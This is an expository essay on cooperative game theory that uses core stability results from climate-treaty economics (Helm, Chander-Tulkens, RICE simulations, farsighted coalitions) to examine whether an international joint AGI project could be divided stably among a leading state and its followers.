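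The steady plan exposes a country to no more pollution than it faced, on average, in the coalitions it belonged to, because outsiders pollute more than members. Outsiders act alone and cut little, and the steady plan replaces their emissions with the lower emissions countries produce as coalition members. The treaty can therefore do at least as well as any timetable, so the game is balanced.

In the example, suppose each of the three pairs runs half the time. L abates 12 units with A and 16 with B, for an average of 14. The averages for A and B are 4 and 4.5. If all three abated their average amounts steadily, total abatement would be 22.5. Under the timetable, average total abatement is only 20 across L's two pairs, 16 across A's and 18 across B's. The steady plan also has slightly lower costs. It is worth 92.4, compared with 62.25 for the timetable and 108 for the joint optimum.

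Flåm assumes only that countries outside a coalition pollute more on average than those inside, and extends the result to several pollutants and to pollution that damages production directly. These more general results don't provide a formula for the division. Helm's theorem guarantees that a stable division exists but doesn't identify it, and when the damage function is curved, the Chander-Tulkens division may or may not be stable.

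### Unequal players in other games

The averaging argument uses little that is specific to pollution. Each country's payoff depends on its own action and on the sum of everyone's actions, and many other games share this structure, among them oligopolies and contests. Stamatopoulos (2018), in *On the γ-core of asymmetric aggregative games*, extends Helm's result to such games without assuming that the players are alike. Write x_i for player i's action, x for the total and u_i(x_i, x) for its payoff. Besides smooth payoffs and equilibria away from the limits of what players can do, the theorem has two conditions:

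- Monotonicity in the total: if a player's own action stays fixed, a larger total lowers every player's payoff, as with pollution, or raises every player's payoff, as with a public good.
- Strong concavity: the extra payoff from doing a little more, ∂u_i/∂x_i + ∂u_i/∂x, strictly falls both as the player's own action grows and as the total grows.

Together they determine how behaviour changes when a coalition forms. If the total is harmful, the coalition's members collectively do less than they would without any agreement, each outsider does at least as much, and the total does not rise. If the total is beneficial, these directions reverse. The averaging argument depends on this result in both cases.

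The three-country example narrowly misses the theorem's conditions because its benefits are linear, so the extra payoff from abating does not fall as total abatement grows. Helm's theorem does cover it. The last step of Stamatopoulos's proof averages payoffs over coalitions, which works only if u_i is jointly concave in the player's own action and the total. Strong concavity does not guarantee this. In a textbook oligopoly with linear demand and constant unit costs, firms satisfy both stated conditions, but their payoffs are not jointly concave. The proof as written therefore does not cover them, though the conclusion may still hold. The pollution model does not have this problem, because income depends only on a country's own emissions and damage only on the total.

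Stamatopoulos leaves open what happens if payoffs are not monotone in the total, or if they depend on who acts as well as on the sum. Both gaps look relevant to an AGI race, though whether such a race meets the conditions is a separate question.

### A simulation with six regions

Climate economists have tested the transfer rule on numerical models of the world economy. The best-known test is in Eyckmans and Tulkens's 2003 paper, *Simulating coalitionally stable burden sharing agreements for the climate change problem*. Their model, adapted from William Nordhaus and Zili Yang's RICE model, divides the world into the United States, Japan, the European Union, China, the former Soviet Union and the rest of the world. Damage in the model is nonlinear, so the proof for linear damage does not apply. To check whether the transfers would work, Eyckmans and Tulkens had to compute the gamma worth of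 each of the 63 possible coalitions and compare it with what the treaty gave that coalition.

According to Bréchet and colleagues, 14 of the 63 coalitions could do better on their own than under the treaty if it included no transfers, but none could if it included them.

An earlier version, *Simulating with RICE Coalitionally Stable Burden Sharing Agreements for the Climate Change Problem* (Eyckmans and Tulkens, 1999), reaches the same result with somewhat different numbers and lists the payoff of every coalition. In that version, 24 coalitions could do better on their own than under the treaty without transfers. One consisted of the United States, Japan, the European Union and the former Soviet Union, roughly the countries that took on targets under the Kyoto Protocol. The table below gives each region's gain over the no-agreement outcome, in billions of 1990 dollars of discounted consumption.

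| Region | Gain without transfers | Transfer | Gain with transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −14 | +248 | +234 |
| Japan | +114 | +14 | +128 |
| European Union | +276 | +57 | +333 |
| China | −934 | +1,304 | +370 |
| Former Soviet Union | −340 | +412 | +72 |
| Rest of the world | +5,096 | −2,035 | +3,061 |

China and the former Soviet Union correspond to L in the three-country example. They can cut emissions cheaply, so an efficient treaty requires large cuts from them. The rest of the world, which includes most poor countries, suffers most of the damage and pays for all the transfers, so the rule is hard to defend as fair. Eyckmans and Tulkens acknowledge this objection but reply that the treaty should be compared with having no treaty, which would leave the rest of the world even worse off.

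Full cooperation raises world consumption by only 0.73 percent over the no-agreement outcome, and every region could secure about 99 percent of its treaty payoff by itself. The core is not empty even though all six regions have strong solo options in that sense. But some coalitions would lose little by leaving, such as the five regions other than Japan, which would lose just 0.04 percent of their consumption if they left together.

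The treaty also costs the world more than it brings in until about 2100. The transfers in the table are present values of consumption over 220 years, and no country could pay them at the start by borrowing against gains that arrive a century later. A real treaty would have to spread the payments out, and Eyckmans and Tulkens had not yet worked out how to do that in their model.

Bréchet and colleagues repeated the 2003 test with newer data on population and technology. The number of coalitions that could gain by leaving a treaty without transfers rose from 14 to 18, but with transfers there were again none. This result also held when they halved the rate at which China's economy becomes less carbon-intensive, and when they made damage rise much more steeply with temperature, which tripled the gain from cooperation.

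### When one country's cuts affect another's income

In all these simulations, a country's emissions cuts affect other countries only through the climate. Kersting and colleagues added world trade. If many countries burn less coal and oil, fuel prices fall, and exporters lose income whether or not they cut their own emissions. A country's income then depends on other countries' emissions as well as its own, so Helm's theorem does not apply.

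They divided the world into eight regions and computed the worth of all 255 coalitions. The core was empty when they set damage at the upper end of the range given by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and when they halved that damage, but non-empty when they doubled it.

Australia and New Zealand, a single region in the model and a large coal exporter, are the clearest source of the trouble. When every region acts alone, this one loses $0.40 trillion to climate damage and abatement. The other seven lose a combined $297.10 trillion if they cooperate without it. To leave neither side worse off than this, a global treaty would have to keep total losses to $297.50 trillion, but losses under the best global treaty are $298.36 trillion. The region emits so little that its membership hardly helps the climate, so the others gain too little to make up for its lost coal income.

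The two figures that rule out the treaty rest on different assumptions about the other seven regions. The exporter's worth is calculated as if those regions split up, cut emissions only a little and keep buying coal, while their own worth is calculated as if they cooperate. In the pollution model without trade, a country that leaves would be better off if the others kept cooperating, so assuming that they split up gives it a low worth and makes it easy to satisfy. A coal exporter is better off if the others stop cooperating, so assuming that its departure ends their cooperation makes its threat to leave a strong one.

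## What would the other states do if the leader left?

The leader's payoff from going alone depends partly on how the followers respond. They might carry on separately, pool their efforts in a rival programme, or try to sabotage the leader's. A state that leaves cannot control how the others respond. Abe and Funaki (2018) point out in *The Unbinding Core for Coalitional Form Games* that a game of this kind therefore has several cores, one for each assumption about the response.

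### Four possible responses

The most cautious assumption is that the others do whatever hurts the departing coalition most, even if they badly hurt themselves too. Game theorists call the resulting core the alpha-core. The beta-core is similar, but the departing coalition sees the others' hostile move before choosing its own.

The threats assumed by the alpha-core are often hard to believe. In a market with two firms, each could flood the market until the other made no profit, so the alpha-core includes every division of the monopoly profit between them, however unequal. Chander (2010), in *Cores of games with positive externalities*, quotes John Harsanyi's objection that each side would more plausibly weigh the harm it could do to the other against its own losses.

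The splitting assumption, which defines the gamma-core, is milder because the remaining states do not try to punish anyone. Under the stay-together assumption, they continue as one bloc.

A fourth possibility is that the remaining states keep doing what they would have done with no agreement. Reddy and Zaccour (2014), in *A friendly computable characteristic function*, study this fixed-action assumption mainly because it saves computation. A climate model with 16 regions has 65,534 coalitions smaller than the full one, and the splitting assumption requires computing a separate equilibrium for almost all of them. With fixed actions, only one equilibrium has to be computed, and the remaining calculations are simpler optimisation problems. Followers might behave this way for a while after a leader left, since data centres and chip factories take years to build.

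The choice makes a large difference in the earlier treaty example, where each unit of abatement is worth 1 to L, 2 to A and 3 to B. The table gives each coalition's worth under three of the assumptions. The alpha column is based on the assumption that the worst an outsider can do is stop abating.

| | Others do their worst | Others split up | Others stay together |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 2 | 7 | 12 |
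| A | 2 | 16 | 42 |
| B | 4.5 | 22.5 | 49.5 |
| LA | 22.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| LB | 40 | 48 | 48 |
| AB | 25 | 45 | 45 |
| L's payoff in the core | 2 to 83 | 7 to 63 | 12 to 16.5 |

If A leaves and L and B keep cooperating, L and B together abate 20 units and A abates 2. A gets 44 from the total, or 42 after subtracting 2 for its own abatement. If L and B split up, A gets only its no-agreement payoff of 16. The fixed-action worths are the same as in the splitting column because an outsider in this example abates the same amount whatever the others do.

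When coalitions are worth more, fewer divisions satisfy them all. Chander proves that a coalition's gamma worth is at least its beta worth, which is at least its alpha worth, so the gamma-core lies inside the beta-core and the beta-core inside the alpha-core. In the pollution model, Reddy and Zaccour show that the fixed-action core is never empty and lies inside the gamma-core. When damage is curved, fixing the outsiders' actions raises a coalition's worth because the outsiders can no longer respond to its cuts by polluting more.

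The stay-together core also lies inside the gamma-core, because a country that leaves does better if the others keep cutting emissions. In this example, the stay-together core excludes the division that Chander and Tulkens's transfers produce, because it gives A 36.83 and A could get 42 by leaving. Other divisions, such as (13.5, 43.5, 51), are still stable.

In some other pollution games, the core is empty under the stay-together assumption. Chander defends the splitting assumption with an example of three identical countries that get 1/3 each if they all cooperate. A country that leaves gets 3/8 if the other two stay together and 0 if they split up. Under the stay-together assumption, each country therefore needs at least 3/8 to stay, which adds up to 9/8, but there is only 1 to share. Helm's guarantee of a non-empty core for the pollution model thus depends on the splitting assumption.

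### A game where the response decides whether a core exists

The leader in an AGI race may be worse off if the other states cooperate, because together they are a stronger competitor. Suppose a leader and two followers, A and B, could run a joint project worth 100. If all three work alone, the leader gets 90 and the followers get nothing. If A and B unite, they get 15 between them and the leader gets 78, because their programme competes with the leader's for customers and influence. If the leader unites with one follower, they get 92 between them and the other follower gets nothing.

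Under the splitting assumption, the leader can claim 90. A and B can claim 15 as a pair, since the leader is then the only state left outside and has nobody to split from. These claims add up to 105, so the core is empty.

Under the stay-together assumption, a leader that leaves faces the united followers and can secure only 78. A division that gives the leader 84 and each follower 8 is then stable. The leader gets more than 78, the followers together get 16 when they could secure 15 on their own, and the leader and either follower together get 92, exactly what they could secure without the other follower. The core is therefore not empty, though the leader's share can range only from 84 to 85.

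The leader can't get 90 while A and B get 15, because the leader gets 90 only if A and B work apart, and they get 15 only if they work together. If the project broke up, the three states would get a total of 90, 92 or 93, depending on who worked with whom, which is always less than 100. In the earlier game with a stronger rival bloc, though, the leader and the bloc could earn a total of 102 by working separately.

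An empty core of this kind can still make a negotiation fail. The leader may expect the followers to split while the followers expect to unite, and if both sincerely believe this, each side may hold out for its full claim. At most one side can be right, but they might not find out which until after the talks have failed.

Abe and Funaki mention earlier work by Funaki and Yamato that distinguishes an optimistic core from a pessimistic one. In the optimistic core, a departing coalition expects the others to group themselves in the way that suits it best, and in the pessimistic core, in the way that suits it worst. Assuming that the others split up is optimistic for the leader in this game but pessimistic in the pollution model. An analyst who borrows the gamma-core from climate economics as a cautious test of stability would therefore give this leader its highest possible claim.

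### When a solo AGI harms or helps the states outside

In the game above, an excluded follower gets 0, as if a foreign AGI had no effect on it. In reality, an AGI built elsewhere could ruin a country's industries or leave it defenceless, but it could also bring new medicines and cheap services. The table compares the rivalry game with a harm game, where a foreign AGI hurts excluded followers, and a spillover game, where it benefits them. In the harm and spillover games, the followers can build nothing without the leader, so uniting does not help them. The joint project is worth 100 in all three games.

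| | Rivalry | Harm | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three separate: L, A, B | 90, 0, 0 | 90, −10, −10 | 90, 4, 4 |
| L against a united AB | 78, 15 | 90, −20 | 90, 8 |
| L with one follower, the other outside | 92, 0 | 92, −10 | 92, 7 |
| L's payoff in the core if the others split | Empty | 90 to 120 | 90 to 92 |
| L's payoff in the core if the others stay together | 84 to 85 | 90 to 120 | Empty |

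In the harm game, each follower loses 10 if it stays outside, so it would pay up to 10 to be included. The division 120, −10, −10 is therefore in the core, and it gives the leader more than the whole joint project is worth. Without the harm, the leader could get at most 100. Harm also raises the total gain from an agreement from 10 to 30, because the joint project leaves no state outside to be harmed. The followers might fairly call this extortion, but the core does not distinguish between paying for a benefit and paying to avoid harm.

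This result depends on membership protecting the followers. If an AGI would put a country's workers out of a job whether or not its government belonged to the project, those job losses would give the government no reason to pay to join.

In the spillover game, the followers benefit from an AGI even if they did not help to build it. Each gets 4 if the leader works alone, and 7 if the leader works with the other follower, as might happen if a two-state project spread its benefits more widely. A follower will not join for less than it expects to get by staying out. If each follower expects the project to collapse without it, each needs at least 4, and the leader can still have its 90. But if each expects the other two states to carry on, both followers demand 7, and the claims add up to 104. The core is then empty, again because the claims rest on expectations that cannot all be true, since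 each follower gets 7 by staying out only if the other joins.

The core is empty in one game if the remaining states stay together and in the other if they split up, even though the leader can get 90 in both when every state acts alone. The results differ because cooperation among the remaining states helps the state that leaves in the first game and hurts it in the second.

### Small coalitions or one large one

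Climate economists have disagreed since the 1990s about how other countries would respond if one left a climate agreement. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, called the two positions the "Small Stable Coalitions" thesis, which holds that only small groups of countries will ever sign a treaty together, and the "Grand Stable Coalition" thesis, which holds that all countries can.

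The pessimists test a treaty for internal and external stability. A treaty is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving while the other members stayed, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett (1994) took this test from the study of cartels and applied it to the environment. They predicted that typically only two or three countries would join without extra incentives, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026). Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis later showed that, with quadratic benefits and costs, no more than four countries join, however many there are.

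In Chander's example, full cooperation fails the test because a country can raise its payoff from 1/3 to 3/8 by leaving. A treaty between two of the countries passes the test. Each member gets 1/8 and would get 0 if either left, while the third country gets 3/8 by staying out and would get only 1/3 by joining.

Internal stability considers only departures by single members, whereas the core also considers departures by groups. *Internal vs. core coalitional stability in the environmental externality game* (Tulkens, 2014) argues that the two tests are compatible, but that a treaty of all countries can pass the internal test in fewer games. With side payments, a joint treaty can be internally stable only if it is worth at least the total of what each member would get by leaving alone. The three-country treaty with L, A and B passes, since these amounts total 103.5 and the treaty is worth 108.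 The treaty in the six-region climate model fails, although the transfers described earlier put it in the gamma-core.

Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, challenge the pessimists' approach. They ask why separate groups of countries would not merge if they could all gain by it. They also object that models with identical countries measure a treaty by its number of signatories and give little information about its effect on the environment, even though a large treaty can be nearly useless. Grabisch and colleagues cite work by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large stable coalitions form only if they include countries that gain a lot from emitting and suffer little damage, and these countries contribute little to the cuts.

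Real treaties give some support to each side. Chander points to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which can come into force only if all current and potential nuclear powers join. On climate, the remaining countries have tended to stay together. Chander asked whether they would carry out the Kyoto Protocol or abandon it after the United States refused to take part, and they carried it out. They also kept the Paris Agreement going when the United States left it.

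### Why the others might choose to split

The obvious objection to the splitting assumption is that splitting hurts the countries that do it. If country 3 leaves in Chander's example, countries 1 and 2 get 1/8 each if they stay together and nothing if they split. Chander replies that they should look beyond the immediate payoff. If they split, all three countries are back where they started, and all three would gain from a new agreement that gave them 1/3 each.

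He models this as a game that can repeat forever. In each round, every country announces whether it will cooperate. If all three agree, they form the full treaty. If only two agree, they can go ahead without the third, which settles the matter, or dissolve their partnership and try again in the next round. Waiting is better for them if

β × 1/3 > 1/8,

where β is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff received a round later. The condition holds if β is greater than 3/8, so only very impatient countries would settle for a treaty of two. If country 3 understands this, it knows that refusing to cooperate will bring it nothing but delay, and it joins at once.

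The argument has two weak points. The repeated game has equilibria besides full cooperation, and Chander selects the efficient one, arguing that all the countries can see it is best for everyone. He also assumes that a country can come back after leaving.

An example from the economist Eric Maskin, which Chander discusses in the 2010 paper, shows why the option of coming back matters. Three players, *a*, *b* and *c*, can produce a public good worth 24 if they all work together. The pairs can produce 12 (*a* and *b*), 13 (*a* and *c*) or 14 (*b* and *c*), and the player left out gets 9 without contributing. With no cooperation, everyone gets 0. The gamma-core contains divisions such as 7 for *a*, 8 for *b* and 9 for *c*. But if each player expects the other two to keep cooperating without it, each demands at least 9, and the total of 27 is more than the 24 available.

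Suppose *a* can irrevocably refuse to work with *b*. The two then compete to recruit *c*. Player *a* will offer *c* at most 4, because *a* and *c* would have only 13 to share and *a* can get 9 by letting *b* and *c* work together. Player *b* can offer slightly more than 4 and keep almost 10. So *b* and *c* form a pair, *a* gets 9 without joining them, and the three end up with 23 when they could have had 24. Player *a* has no reason to recruit *b* instead, because it would then have to give *b* 10 and *c* 9 to bring everyone in, which would leave it with only 5.

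If *a* could change its mind later, *b* and *c* might do better to wait for it to return than to cooperate as a pair. They would get a total of 17 under the division 7, 8, 9, but can produce only 14 as a pair. Chander proves that if the gamma-core of such a game is non-empty and the players would divide the joint gains according to it, full cooperation is the only equilibrium outcome of the repeated game. The proof assumes that the players lose little or nothing by waiting, which Chander concedes is not true of climate negotiations.

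### Looking several moves ahead

Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis proposed a position between the two camps. As Grabisch and colleagues describe it, a country considering leaving the treaty should work out who else would leave and where the departures would stop, rather than assume that the treaty will survive intact or collapse.

Suppose ten identical countries each gain 1 from every unit that any of them abates, and abating *a* units costs a country *a*²/2. Each member of a treaty with *s* members abates *s* units, and each outsider abates 1. With no treaty, each country gets 9.5.

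| Members | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| 6 | 22 | 39.5 |
| 7 | 27.5 | 51.5 |
| 8 | 34 | 65.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

If countries assume that the other members will stay, the largest stable treaty has three members. A member of a four-country treaty gets a payoff of 14, but would get 15.5 if it left and the other three stayed. A member of a three-country treaty gets 11.5 either way, so it has no reason to leave. Under the splitting assumption, where every country acts alone once one leaves, all ten cooperate because leaving would cut a country's payoff from 50 to 9.5.

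A treaty of five countries is stable if its members are farsighted. Each knows that if it left, one of the remaining four would follow and the other three would stay, so it would get 15.5 instead of the 17.5 it has now. Treaties of six and seven are unstable because countries would leave until five members remained, and each country that left would get 29.5. The next stable treaty has eight members, who get 34 each. A treaty of ten is unstable because the first two countries to leave could count on the other eight to stay, and each would get 65.5 instead of the 50 it gets inside.

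The same game produces a treaty of three, eight or ten countries, depending only on what a country expects the others to do after it leaves. The eight-country treaty achieves about three quarters of the possible gain, and the three-country treaty about an eighth.

Grabisch and colleagues model countries joining or leaving a treaty one at a time. The more a country would gain from joining or leaving, the more likely it is to move next. In their example, pollution harms three of four countries and does not affect the fourth. The process always ends with a treaty between two of the three harmed countries.

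The paper then adds a penalty for leaving, which could be money or damage to a country's reputation. If the penalty is at least 1.424, a treaty of all four countries also becomes stable. The unaffected country would gain 1.424 by leaving that treaty, because under it the country cuts emissions and gets nothing in return.

An exit cost keeps members in but does not make outsiders join. In the example, the process reaches the full treaty only if the unaffected country moves first, which has a probability of about 0.19. Otherwise two vulnerable countries form a treaty, and no other country wants to join. Grabisch and colleagues argue that farsighted countries would choose one of the paths to the full treaty, because every country does at least as well there and the vulnerable ones do better.

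Their payoffs also imply that side payments would greatly reduce the exit cost needed to keep all four countries in the treaty. The full treaty is worth 27.8, but the payoffs each country would get by leaving alone add up to 29.0, so side payments are not enough by themselves. An exit cost of about 0.3 per country would be enough if the vulnerable countries also compensated the unaffected one. An AGI project could create a similar cost by making each member post a deposit that it would lose on leaving.

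### When splitting rewards the leader

Chander's argument for splitting works because splitting hurts the country that left. In the rivalry game, splitting would help that country. Suppose the states have agreed to give the leader 84 and A and B 8 each, and the leader then leaves. If A and B split up to force it to return, the leader gets 90 and has no reason to come back. If they unite, it gets 78 and would gain by returning. A and B also benefit immediately from uniting, since they get 15 together and nothing apart. Farsighted followers would therefore stay together, and a leader that anticipated this would not leave.

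Chander notes in a footnote that, in games where forming a coalition harms outsiders, the counterpart to assuming that the remaining players split up is assuming that they unite. He does not develop this case, which would need a different model. Whether real followers could build a programme strong enough to harm the leader is a separate question.

The leader might still hope to break up the bloc after leaving. If A and B share their 15 equally, the leader could recruit A for slightly more than 7.5 and keep almost 84.5 of the 92 that the leader and A would earn together. That is a little more than the 84 it gets in the joint project. The followers can remove this temptation by accepting 7.5 each from the start. That division gives the leader 85 and is still in the stay-together core.

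The other states could also commit in the agreement to continue as a bloc if the leader withdraws. The test-ban treaty has no force unless everyone joins, and a similar rule would be a mistake for them if it kept them from working together without the leader. It would then guarantee the leader 90 outside the project, compared with at most 85 inside it.

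## Does the climate result carry over to a race for AGI?

The climate result carries over only in part. An AGI race may lack the smooth cost and damage functions of the pollution model. The states may also be unable to compensate each other in money, and a project may become less efficient as it gains members. These differences do not necessarily make the core empty, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient for a stable division but not necessary.

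### Restraint against a shared accident

The climate result fits best where states hold back to lower the risk of an accident that would hurt them all. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat uncontrolled superintelligence as a public harm because it threatens both the state that builds it and its rivals. Like cutting emissions, slowing down costs a state income but makes every state safer.

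Suppose a disaster would cost state L 100, state A 200 and state B 300, and each unit of restraint by any state lowers the disaster's probability by one percentage point. A unit is then worth 1 to L, 2 to A and 3 to B, as in the treaty example. If restraint costs the same as abatement did, all the numbers are the same, and A and B again pay L 53.42 under Chander and Tulkens's rule.

The relation between effort and risk is unlikely to be linear. If each unit of development carries an independent 5 percent chance of disaster, the first 20 units create a 64 percent risk, and the next 20 add only 23 percentage points. Helm's theorem, however, requires harm to rise at a constant or increasing rate. The slowing rise in risk may favour a broad agreement, since large cuts in development then reduce risk proportionately more than small ones, but the theorem no longer guarantees one.

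Risk may also depend on who acts. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. Restraint by the other firm makes no difference while it is behind, so the sum of everyone's efforts no longer determines the risk.

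If only the leader's restraint matters, though, the core is non-empty, because it contains the division that gives each follower its no-agreement payoff and the leader everything else. Followers cannot reduce the risk without the leader, so they gain nothing by leaving together. A coalition that includes the leader would restrain development at least as much as the leader would alone, so the followers outside it would get at least their no-agreement payoffs. The full agreement could copy that coalition's plan and pay the outsiders only their no-agreement payoffs, so the coalition's members get at least as much in total by staying.

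In the example, if only L's restraint counts, L holds back by 24 units and the three states get 72 in total. L can receive anything from 2 to 52. This argument does not depend on how fast harm rises, but it assumes that the leader stays ahead while it holds back.

### A contest for a single prize

In a standard model of a contest, each state's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Write x_i for state i's effort, X for the total and c_i for the state's cost per unit of effort. If the prize is worth 1, the state's expected payoff is

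u_i = x_i/X − c_i x_i.

The payoff depends only on the state's own effort and the total, and it falls as the total rises, as Stamatopoulos's theorem requires. The difficulty is his other condition, strong concavity, under which the gain from a little more effort must shrink as either x_i or X grows. Here that gain is

1/X − x_i/X² − c_i.

The marginal effect of a state's effort x_i on its share x_i/X of total effort X is (X − x_i)/X². This effect shrinks as x_i grows with X fixed. As X grows with x_i fixed, it changes at the rate (2x_i − X)/X³, which is negative only if x_i is less than half of X. Strong concavity therefore fails once one state supplies more than half the effort, as a dominant leader would. Even below one half, the published proof does not cover contests, because x_i/X is never jointly concave in x_i and X.

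Suppose each unit of effort costs the dominant state, L, 0.1 and costs each of its rivals, A and B, 1. If all three compete, L supplies about 90 percent of the effort and expects a payoff of 0.82. If A and B unite, they cut their combined effort from 0.091 to 0.083, and L cuts its own from 0.86 to 0.83. Under the theorem's conditions, an outsider would exert at least as much effort as before, but a dominant state reduces its effort when its rivals reduce theirs.

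The core is still non-empty. A joint project of all the states has no rivals, so it can win the prize with almost no effort, and v(N) is therefore 1.

| | Others split up | Others stay together |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.819 | 0.826 |
| A or B alone | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| L with one follower | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| A and B | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| L's payoff in the core | 0.82 to 0.99 | 0.83 to 0.98 |

Racing uses up 18 percent of the prize. A joint project would save that surplus, which is much larger than the less than 1 percent that A and B could secure as a pair. Three equally efficient states would use up two thirds of the prize by racing, so they would have even more to gain from a joint project.

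*When does universal peace prevail?* (Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran, 2002) analyses such contests among identical players who share a prize equally within each group. Each player's cost rises with the square of its effort. A single group of all the players is efficient because it wastes nothing on fighting. With three players, that group gives each a third of the prize. A player that leaves gets a payoff of 2/9 if the other two split up, but 3/8 if they stay together and each chooses its own effort.

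The leaver does so well because the other two put in less effort when each bears the full cost of its own effort but gets only half of what the pair wins. If the two coordinate their effort, the leaver gets only about 0.29 and would do better to stay. Bloch and colleagues also study a game in which players form groups one after another, anticipating how the rest will respond. In that game, the only equilibrium outcome is a single group of all the players.

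Unequal players can also reach full agreement, though this may depend on their bargaining power. *Coalition Formation in a Contest Game with Three Heterogeneous Players* combines a contest with a model of bargaining and finds that all three players join together whenever their shares of bargaining power match their relative efficiency.

### A threshold for success

In the contest, a little more effort always slightly raises the chance of success. AGI may instead require a minimum scale, below which a programme achieves nothing. Suppose AGI takes 70 units of compute. L has 70, and A and B have 35 each. If only one programme succeeds, its success is worth 100. If two rival programmes succeed, each success is worth 40. The joint project is worth 100.

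If L leaves and the followers split up, only L succeeds, and it gets 100. A and B can secure 40 together because their combined compute is enough to match L's. These claims add up to 140, so the core is empty.

If the followers stay together after L leaves, L gets only 40. But L and either follower could still secure 100 together, because the other follower could not build AGI alone. A division that satisfies both pairs gives A and B nothing, but A and B could get 40 by leaving together. The core is therefore empty under this assumption too.

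The averaging argument behind the climate result fails here because a steady average effort can achieve less than switching between high and low effort. If A and B pooled 70 units half the time, they could succeed half the time, but a constant 35 units would never succeed.

The core depends on how the threshold compares with what each group can assemble:

| Compute needed | Who can succeed | Core |
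|---|---|---|
| 36 to 70 | L alone, or A and B together | Empty |
| 71 to 105 | L with at least one follower | L gets 100 |
| 106 to 140 | Only all three together | Any division with no negative share |

If the requirement rises from 70 to 71, L can no longer build AGI alone, yet the core gives L everything because the followers can no longer build it without L, and L needs only one of them. If the requirement stayed at 70 but A and B had 34 units each, they could not build AGI together, and the only core division would again give L 100.

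Large fixed costs empty the core here only because two separate groups can each meet them and the joint project gains nothing from its second 70 units of compute. If the extra compute made the joint project more valuable, the core would be non-empty once v(N) reached 120 under the stay-together assumption, or 140 under the splitting assumption. Economies of scale support a joint project if they continue up to full membership, but undermine it if they stop at a size that some members can reach without the rest.

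In the preliminary paper *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) argue that AI has both gradual and sudden returns. Past arms races often had diminishing returns, since the hundredth ship adds less to a fleet than the first. A nearly finished nuclear weapon, by contrast, has little value until the last breakthrough. AI research yields useful products along the way, but they think the race to transformative AI resembles the race for the first bomb more than the later build-up of warheads.

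### Control and security as part of the payoff

The calculations so far assume that states can transfer all the gains, which may not be true of political control. In the base case, the joint project is worth 100 and the leader can get 90 alone. Suppose that 70 of the 100 comes from control over the AGI and 30 from income, and that the states have no other money for side payments. If control is divided in proportion to votes and each state has an equal vote, the leader gets 23⅓ from control, so its payoff is only 53⅓ even if it receives all the income. To reach 90, it would need all the income and six sevenths of the votes.

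Obstacles to transfers also limit the groups that might leave. In the earlier game, any pair of the three equal states can secure 80 and all three can secure 100, so the core is empty when payoffs are freely transferable. But suppose a two-state project must have one commander, so that the senior partner gets 60 and the junior partner 20, and neither can pay the other. An equal split of the 100 is then stable, because no state would give up 33⅓ to become a junior partner. Indivisible control can therefore prevent a stable division or create one, depending on whether it constrains the joint project more than the breakaway projects.

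A leader can sometimes offer a laggard knowledge instead of money. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares some discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. They compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. Such an exchange can work when a lump-sum payment would not, because the laggard could take the money and resume racing.

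### The cost of a large membership

The climate theorem assumes that adding members never makes the agreement less efficient. An AGI project may break this assumption, since more members can mean more bureaucracy and leaks. The loss needed to empty the core varies greatly between the examples. In the base case, the pairs' worths add up to 193, so the core is empty if the joint project is worth less than 96.5, a loss of more than 3.5 percent. In the contest between L, A and B, the core is non-empty for losses up to about 17 percent, because racing is so wasteful.

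Suppose each member has an independent 2 percent chance of leaking the project's secrets, and a leak halves the project's worth. A project with three members would lose about 3 percent of its worth on average, and one with ten members about 9 percent. The surplus in the base case would just cover the loss from three members. The probabilities are invented, and real leaks would probably not be independent, but the example shows that a small risk per member can matter when the surplus is small.

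A joint project should be compared with a national project that has its own bureaucracy and leaks, so only the added drawbacks of having foreign members count against the joint one. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that an American government project have a board with binding authority, internal auditors, a separate risk-monitoring team and procedures for halting work. She also cites a RAND finding that protecting model weights from determined states may be impossible without government help.

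Admitting a particular state may take away more value than that state contributes. If the leader and B are worth 98 together, and admitting A lowers the total to 97, then no division among all three can be stable, because the leader and B would do better without A. A smaller club might solve this, but it raises the problem of whom to leave out.

### Sharing a technology with competing users

Economists have studied a similar problem in patent licensing. The owner of an invention can license it to several firms, but each licence makes the others less valuable because the firms compete. Naoki Watanabe and Shigeo Muto model this as a cooperative game in "Stable Profit Sharing in Patent Licensing", published in *4th Twente Workshop on Cooperative Game Theory* (2005), edited by Driessen, Khmelnitskaya and Timmer. In their model, the owner has no factories, so it cannot exploit the invention alone.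 Firms may negotiate over licences but may not form cartels in the product market.

The table applies their linear model to three identical firms. It assumes that the price falls by 1 for each unit sold, the first unit would sell for 12 more than it costs to make, and the invention cuts unit costs by 4. The last column shows what the owner could collect if each licensed firm kept the profit of 9 it would earn if nobody had a licence.

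| Licences | Profit of each licensed firm | Profit of each unlicensed firm | Left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 36 | 4 | 27 |
| 2 | 25 | 1 | 32 |
| 3 | 16 | – | 21 |

The owner does best with two licences, but that arrangement is not in the core. The firm without a licence earns 1 and would be willing to replace a licensed firm that keeps more than 1. This competition would push the licensed firms' earnings down to 1. But all three firms could then refuse to buy licences and earn 9 each. Licensing all three firms is not in the core either, because the owner and two of the firms could do better by excluding the third.

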